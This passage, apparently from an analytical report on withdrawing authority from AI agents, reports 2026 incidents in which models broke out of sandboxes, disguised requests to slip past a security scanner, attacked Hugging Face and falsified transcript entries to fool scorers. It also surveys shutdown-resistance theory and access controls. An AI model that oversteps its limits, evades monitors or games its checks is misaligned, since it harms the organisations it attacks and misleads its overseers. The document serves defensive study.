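The rates Hopman and colleagues measured did rise sharply when the prompt contained a few phrases encouraging initiative. Järviniemi and colleagues found that instructions to act independently were among the strongest influences on misbehaviour in their study. Both results matter at the base because a commander who wants the network defended overnight is quite likely to tell the agent to use its own judgement. Neither result suggests that the agents had a hidden goal.

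## When agents take more authority than they were given

The stop-order tests cover what an agent does after somebody ends its task. An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has withdrawn any of it. It can widen its authority without meeting any obstacle, as when the base's agent searches the hospital's computers, or it can go around a refusal from a person or a technical control by reaching the blocked result another way.

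An agent can exceed its authority by mistake or knowingly. Suppose the commander finds that the agent has isolated a hospital computer. If the inventory listed that computer under the supply office, the agent relied on incorrect information. If the agent thought "the base's computers" included the hospital's, it misread the order. But if the log shows that the agent noted the hospital was off limits and still went in after an intruder, a better inventory or a clearer order would not have stopped it.

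### Mistakes, and what follows them

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A model in that position can attack a real company by mistake.

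An agent's response to discovering its mistake is more informative than the mistake itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a research model that could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. At one point it recognised that it was in a cloud account with "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge" (a hacking exercise) and stopped its attack. Under the block-one-route test, the missing target was like a broken cable, so looking for another route was not defiance. The model passed the important part of the test by stopping when it recognised its mistake.

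In other runs, the models did not stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two preliminary reasons. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established how well the models understood that the systems were real, so these cases fall somewhere between a mistake and an overstep.

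### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer case. OpenAI had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, it gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the speedrun's instructions ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the isolated computer that carried out its actions, blocked the upload. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the results.

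The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to publish, but not why it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox. OpenAI's order and the sandbox both indicated that the results should stay inside the company, so the model had little reason to think the block was a fault when it started looking. It failed the version of the block-one-route test in which the block is deliberate.

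Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. OpenAI's explanation is that they were less persistent and didn't find a weakness. Some may have respected the block, while others may have tried and failed to get past it. An operator looking only at the outcome couldn't tell these cases apart, and might take both as good behaviour and trust the next model because of it.

Withdrawing a model's access does not stop others from using what it has already published. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, including a series of records that credit the model's submission.

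In a second case, no conflicting instruction explained the behavior. The same model, asked to solve a problem, noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for, and said so in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. An agent can therefore get around a refusal without hiding anything from its operator, but this disclosure doesn't help an operator who isn't reading the comments.

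### Persistence, and what OpenAI changed

The model was designed to be persistent. Two months earlier OpenAI had announced that it had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, the kind of problem where it helps to keep trying after many failures. In a sandbox, as in a hard proof, the model runs into things that don't work yet. Unless training teaches it to treat the two differently, a model that keeps trying to complete a proof will probably also keep trying to get past a sandbox.

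OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it to a limited group. It turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. Some overstepping may therefore be forgetting, which is closer to error. The base's agent could forget in the same way, because the instruction that puts the hospital off limits is at the start of a text that gets longer all night.

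Another change was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Approving actions one at a time had not been enough, because each could look acceptable while together they led to a result the user would never have approved.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to clear some stuck programs by ending every program it had permission to end, and failed only because the command timed out. That is a nuisance on a research machine, but on the base's network the same command might have ended the program that watches the agent. The replay is also a weak test, because a model does not always repeat its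 earlier behaviour and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators linked a break-in at another company to agents from a separate set of tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) outlines the incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must turn a known software weakness into a working attack and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. The agents found ways around both restrictions,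 shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and between 10 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face cut them off, and OpenAI stopped the evaluation about a week later.

Three researchers from METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' motives, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that used the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Of those that had been on it for at least four hours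 when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use did not allow an attack. They soon worked out their flags by other means. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and reject a shortcut. They went to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this was a stronger motive than stealing answers, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no answers.

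The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing, and they could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

The agents' reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task, so error or misreading cannot explain why they joined. One wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." METR found that agents went ahead because they expected the research into the scorer to be widely useful and were inclined to help their peers.

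Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Other agents looked for those with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. When one agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another. Agents also sent each other orders to hold or stop, which some obeyed and others ignored. None of the senders had authority over the others, so an agent that takes such orders seriously could be persuaded to exceed its limits as easily as to keep to them.

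OpenAI had also unintentionally run something like the block-one-route test. On 5 July, after agents in earlier training runs had overloaded a shared system, its security team closed a known route to greater access and removed exposed credentials. It then rebuilt the system, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and reached the internet again. This is good evidence that closing one route doesn't stop many agents looking for others, but weak evidence that the agents were defiant. Those active on 8 July may never have used the old route and had no reason to know it was closed.

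METR's account of motive has limits. The three researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and they could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says no removal affected its conclusions except where noted. The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

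The records are not entirely reliable either. Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently always as small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR finding altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both agree that the target was the automated scorer and that there was little sign of agents trying to fool people. The distinction matters little to the commander, because a falsified log misleads anyone who reads it.

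### How often agents overstep

An incident on this scale is weak evidence of how often such incidents occur, because investigators went looking for it after it happened. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured rates in its own tests.

In the first, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a cyber evaluation. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for prohibited hacking, were off. The institute found no resulting harm and no direct escape from the test environment. With only 122 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere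 from 5% to 14%.

The other test took place entirely in simulation, again with OpenAI's classifiers off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks corrupt software that other organisations then install.

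The figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so they don't show that Astra is nearly five times as inclined to overstep as Sol. Sol may have tried more often than 6.3% suggests. The blog post *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites another of the institute's results, that Sol attempted to cheat on 12.6% of its tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8%. In at least half of Sol's attempts, it had noticed the constraint it was breaking. The difference between attempted and completed attacks offers a commander little comfort, because an agent that tries to overstep and fails could succeed after an upgrade.

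Rates measured without safeguards are higher than customers should expect. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. The base's agent, however, would run in a harness built by the Army or a contractor. It might also need weaker classifiers, as some of Anthropic's partners already do for defensive work, because defending a network involves many of the activities that classifiers are meant to block.

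### Overstepping during ordinary work

Most of the oversteps so far happened in hacking tests, where finding a way past an obstacle is the assignment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, covers ordinary use as well. It sorts the cases into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
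- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Working around the data restriction and the fetching tool's limits both count as going around a refusal, and running commands on the server looks like widening. The form could be an overstep, a misreading or a plain mistake. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic withheld details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House.

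Anthropic reports minimal real-world effects and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. It has still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The limits on the fetching tool are the most relevant to withdrawal, because a commander would use similar minor technical restrictions to narrow an agent's authority, and an agent could easily mistake one for a fault.

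OpenAI apparently now treats a model's staying within the authority it was given as a condition of release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a newspaper's account of private tests, so it is better evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes the problem than of how often the model overstepped.

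### What pushes an agent past its limits

Conflicting or mistaken instructions account for part of this behaviour, including the GitHub post and the attacks by models that had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If a description turns out to be false, the agent has to guess what its operator would want, whereas an order still applies if a connection is open. A commander narrowing an agent's authority should likewise write "do not isolate computers", because an agent told "you cannot isolate computers" may find that it can and not treat the statement as a ban. But better wording would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, many of which recognised that the attack was out of bounds.

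There is stronger evidence that training rewarded them for overstepping. In one training task that OpenAI reviewed, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that didn't allow this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Cheating and probing of this kind increased during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack.

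A rise during training could have other causes, so Anthropic trained one of its larger models on 80 real training environments in which it was possible to cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour. It doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI, and Anthropic picked environments with known flaws, which would be much less common in a normal training run. Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion that its own quality control prevented something worse.

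How far an agent takes the habit then depends on its persistence. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to find the board. For this reason, Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent.

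A partial withdrawal can leave the base's agent with a mission it has no permitted way to complete, as happened to the agents on the message board. That is another reason for the commander to change the mission along with the authority.

The remaining explanation is the theoretical one, that agents take more access because access helps with almost any goal. Some of what happened fits it well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group later. The theory also covers agents that pursue only the goals they were assigned. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test has taken access as a means to that end, as the theory predicts. Axios and others took some reassurance from the models' apparent focus on their assigned evaluations rather than on goals of their own, but that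 focus is consistent with the theory.

Other details fit it less well. An agent that weighed losses against gains would not have wrecked its own task for strangers, and might have tried submitting its flag before attacking a company. The hundredfold drop in ChatGPT's harness is also hard to explain if access is valuable in every setting, unless the system prompt in effect gave the agents a different goal. A habit of passing tests by any means, which training had rewarded and long runs gave room to develop, explains more of the evidence. If that habit was the cause, the system prompt is a fragile safeguard, because OpenAI's models were losing track of their instructions on those same long runs.

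## Agents designed to accept withdrawal

The agents in the recent tests and incidents had learned mainly to finish tasks, and they accepted limits only as far as their instructions, habits or harness made them. Researchers have tried to design agents that would have no reason to resist a withdrawal, whatever their mission. This work is mostly theory about simplified agents. Each design tries to make false a premise of the argument that a mission gives an agent reason to keep its authority.

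### Letting the commander decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that tries to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The human knows how much she would gain or lose from the robot's planned action, but she can't write out all her preferences for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch.
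2. It can announce its plan and wait. The human then lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off, which counts as zero.

Suppose the base's agent finds signs of infection on the supply office's computers and plans to isolate them, but doesn't know whether the commander cares more about the infection or the convoy. It estimates a 0.6 chance that the isolation would be worth +10 to the commander and a 0.4 chance that it would be worth −20. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the commander will allow the isolation in the first case and stop it in the second, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

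Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting for her decision is never worse for the agent than acting without her or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The human overrules only bad plans, so the agent loses nothing when she does. Losing authority therefore does not set back this agent's goal.

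The result holds only if the human's choice depends on whether the plan is good. If the commander decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. So the agent has a reason to welcome the commander's order that does not apply to a power cut, which stops good and bad plans alike.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that its plan is good. Suppose that after some months on the base it puts the chance of +10 at 0.95 and the chance of −20 at 0.05. Acting is now worth 8.5. If the commander misjudges one in ten good plans and one in ten bad ones, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, so the agent acts without asking.

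| Agent's belief about the plan | Acting | Switching off | Waiting, if the commander never errs | Waiting, if the commander errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 chance of +10, 0.4 chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 chance of +10, 0.05 chance of −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |

In the second row, the commander's check prevents losses worth 0.9 on average but blocks gains worth 0.95. The agent stops asking once the commander's error rate passes about 9.5%. The less certain agent in the first row keeps asking until the error rate reaches about 43%.

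Sometimes an agent should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. This is a problem for the base because the agent itself judges whether the commander is more like the toddler or a competent adult.

### A hurried commander

A person overseeing an agent can stop a good plan or allow a bad one, and people don't make these two mistakes equally often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human error and shows that the agent's best choice depends on only five quantities: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, how often the human allows a good plan, and how often the human stops a bad one.

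If a commander approves every request unread, waiting for approval is worth the same as acting without it. For the less certain agent both are worth −2, so it would do better to switch itself off than to ask. If the commander refuses every request because the convoy is late and there is no time to read them, waiting is worth zero, and the more confident agent has a strong reason to act without approval.

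Wängberg and colleagues also mention people who can't process information fast enough, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. The calculation can include the loss from delay. The less certain agent would accept a loss of up to 6, but the confident one would accept at most 1, even from a commander who never errs. Delay does a lot of harm during an attack on the network.

The off-switch game offers the least protection against an agent that has grown confident about what the commander wants, even if the agent is wrong. An agent that is unsure will treat an order at 14:00 to stop isolating computers as strong evidence of the commander's wishes, but one that has watched the commander approve hundreds of isolations may attribute the order to stress.

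Designers can't solve this by keeping the agent very unsure of what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the agent less valuable to its user, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their game involves a single decision and that the human is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the agent might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The commander's email could be such a source for the base's agent.

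The agent's confidence matters less when the commander knows something the agent doesn't. Even an agent that understood the commander's preferences perfectly should accept the withdrawal if the commander has just learned that the convoy is carrying blood for a field hospital. The agent could recognise such cases more easily if the commander gave the reason along with the order.

### Caring about the work but not about its length

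A different approach doesn't rely on the agent's opinion of the commander. Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button don't apply to an agent that can't compare every pair of outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training such agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length.

If the base's agent compares two possible runs that both end at 16:00, it prefers the one with fewer intrusions. If one run ends at 16:00 and the other at midnight, it has no preference, however good or bad either run is. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

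People's preferences have gaps like this too. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always pick mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No scoring system can represent these choices, because if pistachio scored the same as mint, it would have to score lower than mint with chocolate chips. Most people would form a preference if one option improved enough, but Thornley's agent never prefers a run to one of a different length, however much the run improves.

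Choosing at random need not make the agent resist shutdown half the time, because a real agent's actions only change the odds of stopping at 16:00 rather than midnight, without making either certain. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give up anything to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Similarly, if a shop spins a wheel to choose a customer's free ice cream, a customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel.

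He illustrates the result with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent can allow a shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping early | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, while allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent ignores the odds and compares the two options separately for each length of operation. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it stops early or late, so it always allows shutdown.

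The agent in this example accepts shutdown even though its goal is useless, which is the proposal's main attraction. Training an agent never to resist is hard because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work is not. Being neutral about length is simpler to learn, so Thornley offers it as a third line of defence in case developers fail both to give the agent the right goals and to make it averse to resisting.

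The proof applies whenever resisting uses some of the agent's resources. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power. An agent could still block its own switch by accident. At the base, a firewall rule meant to keep out intruders might also cut off the technicians' console. He recommends having several independent ways to stop an agent, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

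### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores its effect on the odds of shutdown will be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Theft makes it 99% likely that people will shut the agent down before it can earn a further $100. The agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in more whether it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) or not ($102 rather than $101). Similarly, the base's agent might isolate the supply office's computers without considering that this is likely to make the commander shut it down.

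Thornley replies that the damage is limited, because people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and can tolerate once. It is weaker for a network under attack, where the first mistake may do serious damage, and weaker still for an agent with weapons.

The agent may also make arrangements before any order arrives. Suppose it will soon learn how much it can earn, and it can first build a robot that will keep it running if the news is good. Its longer runs then include more of the profitable ones. In Thornley's figures, the average earnings of a longer run rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while those of a shorter run stay at $2, so the agent builds the robot, but not if doing so costs $1. He concludes that operators should make such commitments expensive. He expects an agent that makes one anyway to choose the cheapest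 way, which will probably be easy to spot.

At the base, the robot would be a delegate, and an agent can create delegates with very little effort. Thornley points out that copies of a neutral agent are neutral too, but this doesn't help with other kinds of delegates, such as a scheduled job, which has no preferences and runs as scheduled.

### Training for neutrality

To produce such an agent, developers would give it the same choice many times and reduce its reward whenever it picked a run of the same length as before, without letting it see or remember its earlier picks. The agent then can't alternate between lengths, so the best it can do is choose one at random. Thornley reports that this worked well when he and his co-authors tried it on simple learning agents.

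The experiment shows that the training method can produce the intended pattern of choices. It is weak evidence about an agent like the base's, because the simple learning agents it used start with no habits, while a language model starts with many, from human writing and from earlier training that rewarded finishing. A language model would also have to recognise that every message or hint bearing on its own shutdown is about how long it will run, and experiments on simple learning agents can't show whether it would.

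### When the commander takes away only one power

Suppose the commander withdraws the power to isolate computers at 14:00 but leaves the agent running until midnight. The run is equally long either way, so Thornley's agent can have a preference between keeping the power and losing it. It will presumably prefer to keep the power, because that helps it keep intruders out.

Thornley deliberately built in this kind of preference. He suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a specific signal, so that the agent still tries to avoid being put out of action in any other way. In his example, a robot that collects rubbish has to cross a busy road. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of doing four units of work or none. If it waits for a gap, it will certainly do three. The shutdown signal comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares an average of two units with three and waits.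 By the same reasoning, the base's agent would try to avoid losing a power, as it would try to avoid being hit by a car.

Thornley's design removes an agent's incentive to evade a complete stop but leaves its smaller incentive to evade the loss of one power. In the earlier arithmetic, an ordinary agent gained 1 by evading the loss of one power and 25 by evading a complete stop. Thornley's agent also gains 1 in the first case, so it evades. In the second case, evading brings it no benefit and leaves it 5 worse off.

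Thornley confines his argument to shutdown and leaves out the other requirements that Soares and colleagues set, such as accepting modification.

The narrow definition also affects the order in which technicians should work. If they cancel the agent's credentials before sending the shutdown signal, the agent loses its powers in the middle of a run, which it had a reason to prevent. Sending the signal first avoids the problem.

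The commander could complete a partial withdrawal by shutting the agent down and starting a new one with narrower authority. Thornley similarly recommends shutting down and retraining reckless agents. The replacement would leave the base without a defender for a few minutes, and the new agent would need an account of the unfinished firewall change. It would also prefer having more powers, as the old one did, but it would have to acquire the withdrawn power, which is usually harder than keeping it.

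Developers might instead extend the training so that an agent learns to have no preference between runs in which its permissions end at different times. Thornley cites a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that the same method could work wherever people want an agent to have preferences within each of several situations but none between them. But one permission that can end at any of ten hours creates ten situations, and five such permissions create 100,000. Even then, an agent that was neutral about losing the power to isolate computers would still aim to keep intruders out by any means it had left, including a firewall rule with the same effect.

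### Learning nothing from interruptions

An agent that keeps learning while it works, and receives less reward whenever an officer interrupts it, may learn to avoid the officer. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for agents that would not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property, and that Sarsa, another standard method, needs only an easy change.

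Sarsa and Q-learning differ in how they estimate what an action is worth. Suppose that searching the supply office leads to work worth 10, but half the time an officer steps in and makes the agent sit idle, which is worth nothing. Sarsa bases its estimate on what the agent actually does next, including whatever the officer makes it do. Its estimate settles at 5, and the agent starts to favour other offices or, if it can, to get rid of the officer. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best thing the agent could have done next, so the estimate stays at 10. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the general form of this idea, which is to update the agent after an interruption as though it had received exactly the reward it expected.

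The method prevents one cause of a learned tendency to avoid interruption, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid it. An agent that plans can predict that an interruption would get in its way without having experienced one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two lines of work as complementary, since they study when an agent's best plan includes leaving the off switch alone.

Safe interruptibility also discards information, because the agent learns nothing from the withdrawal itself. The commander withdrew the power to isolate computers because the isolations were delaying a convoy. A good agent would remember that the next day, but somebody has to teach a safely interruptible agent the reason separately.

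### Stop orders before everything else

Another possibility is to make the penalty for evading shutdown infinitely larger than any reward from the mission. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for doing this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A valuable enough mission could outweigh a finite penalty, but not an infinite one. The agent first compares its options by whether they respect the stop order and considers the mission only to break ties, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match.

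Perez notes that the scheme works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". If the base's agent puts stopping before everything else, it will stop at 14:00 with its firewall change half made. The commander could word the order to let the agent finish the change first, but the agent would then have to decide what counts as finishing, and its mission gives it a reason to interpret that broadly.

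An agent can never be sure that it will notice every stop order. If it cares infinitely more about obeying than about the mission, it should accept any loss to the mission for even a tiny improvement in its chance of noticing. It might then spend the night watching for messages from the commander instead of watching the network. Designers could tell it to ignore small differences in that chance, but they would have to decide how small, and the agent could still take risks just below the threshold.

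### Agents that want to stop

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. They argue that developers could instil this goal through reinforcement learning, that it avoids some of the dangerous intermediate aims that other goals encourage, and that it provides trip wires for dangerous capabilities. If such a system became able to break out of its limits, it would naturally use that ability first to reach its off switch, which would reveal the ability while doing little harm.

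*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an earlier design would shut itself down instead of doing any work, and the same objection applies to an agent like this. To prevent this, its operators would have to keep the switch out of its reach and press it as a reward for a finished job. The agent would then need its tools to earn the reward, so it would have a reason to keep its firewall powers, and partial withdrawal would be as difficult as before.

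An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the switch may try to make somebody else press it. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome it. In the most worrying version, the agent does damage to get itself shut down, and does a lot because that is more likely to work. Any agent whose goal depends on what people do has some reason to manipulate them, but most such agents don't benefit from alarming their operators. An agent that wants to be shut down would also make a poor sentry, because an intruder who tries to switch it off is giving it what it wants.

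*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) makes a related proposal, which Perez summarises as giving an agent the primary goal of being switched off, rather than just making it tolerate shutdown. The agent could also have other goals, and do useful work to serve them while the switch was out of reach. It would act on its primary goal only when it became powerful enough to get past its operators, as a boiler's relief valve opens only when the pressure is too high.

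This design makes most sense as protection against an agent that has already escaped every other control, since a commander in that position would welcome any shutdown. It helps much less in ordinary operation, when the agent's other goals would guide its behavior and give it the usual reasons to hold on to authority. An agent that can trick its operators but can't yet shut itself down might also provoke them into shutting it down.

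### The base at 14:00

If the base's agent had one of these designs, and the training had worked, the commander could expect the following:

| Design | If the commander shuts the agent down | If the commander removes only the power to isolate computers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure what the commander wants | Accepts, unless it is confident that the commander is wrong | The same |
| Neutral about when its run ends | Accepts, if resisting would cost it anything | May try to keep the power |
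| Safely interruptible learner | Doesn't learn from this to resist next time, but may already have a reason to | The same, if its trainers treat the change as an interruption |
| Stop orders first | Accepts at once, even in the middle of a firewall change | Accepts if its builders counted this as a stop order |
| Wants to shut down | Accepts gladly | May try to keep the power if it helps to earn a shutdown |

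The commander's best option with any of them is usually to stop it completely and then grant it new, narrower authority. The exception is a confident agent of the first kind, which may reject either order if it thinks the commander is mistaken.

None of the designs would make the agent cancel tasks it had already started or scheduled. The neutral agent accepts its own shutdown but has no reason to cancel the 18:00 job first, and the agent that prioritizes stop orders may not have time to. The agent would also still need a way to tell the commander's order from a forged one. Neutrality makes forgery a bigger problem, because an agent that won't use any resources to avoid a shutdown has no reason of its own to check the order.

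The commander also has to trust that the training worked. Thornley argues against relying on giving an agent the right goals partly because it is hard to check what the agent has learned. His own condition is also hard to check, although a simpler lesson should be easier to test. Technicians could offer a copy of the agent many choices between longer and shorter runs and see whether it picks at random. The results would be better evidence than one successful stand-down, but only for choices similar to those tested.

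## Withdrawing access without relying on the agent

Because the commander cannot be sure that an agent has learned to accept withdrawal, the base also needs ways to withdraw the agent's authority that work whatever its motives are. The gun is easy to stop because it meets the six assumptions by its nature, but the people who install an agent have to build a substitute for each one.

### Checks at the firewall

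The gun does not anticipate the stop (1). Nobody can reliably keep an agent from doing so, because any email or log entry it reads may hint at the order. But technicians can make the firewall check the agent's permission each time a request arrives, so that whether a request goes through depends on whether the permission still stands, not on what the agent expects. *The kill switch that never got pressed*, a blog post from Cerbos, which sells authorisation software, describes a version in which the permission is tied to a task. Once the operator withdraws it, the agent's next request fails, however far into the task the agent is.

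The firewall doesn't have to be as clever as the agent to block its access. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that a network rule can block the internet without any understanding of how an agent plans to reach it. This should remain true as agents get better at planning, though Lu warns that it doesn't extend to every safety condition. The firewall can easily check whether a request carries a valid permission, but checking whether a new rule effectively isolates a computer is much harder, because several narrow rules can together have nearly the same effect as one broad rule.

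Technicians can also limit what the agent learns in advance. Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends sending monitoring results to people through a channel the agent cannot read, because an agent that learns what the monitors flagged may change its behaviour. The base's agent reads network traffic, so the commander should not discuss the withdrawal by ordinary email.

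The gun cannot act beforehand to prevent the stop (2), but the agent can if the technicians' tools are within its reach. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that developers should expect models to attack the safeguards themselves, and that each safeguard needs others that work independently of it. If an agent can defeat each of two controls one time in ten, it defeats both one time in a hundred only if the two chances are independent. If both controls run on the same server, an agent that takes over the server defeats both. At the base, independence means running the permission checks and the technicians' console on machines that the agent does not administer.

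### How to cancel a credential

The gun's authority sits in one place (3). The agent's sits in every credential that some system will accept, and technicians can end it more easily if a single permission service issues them all. A common arrangement works like this:

1. The agent's harness proves its identity to the permission service with a key that the model never sees.
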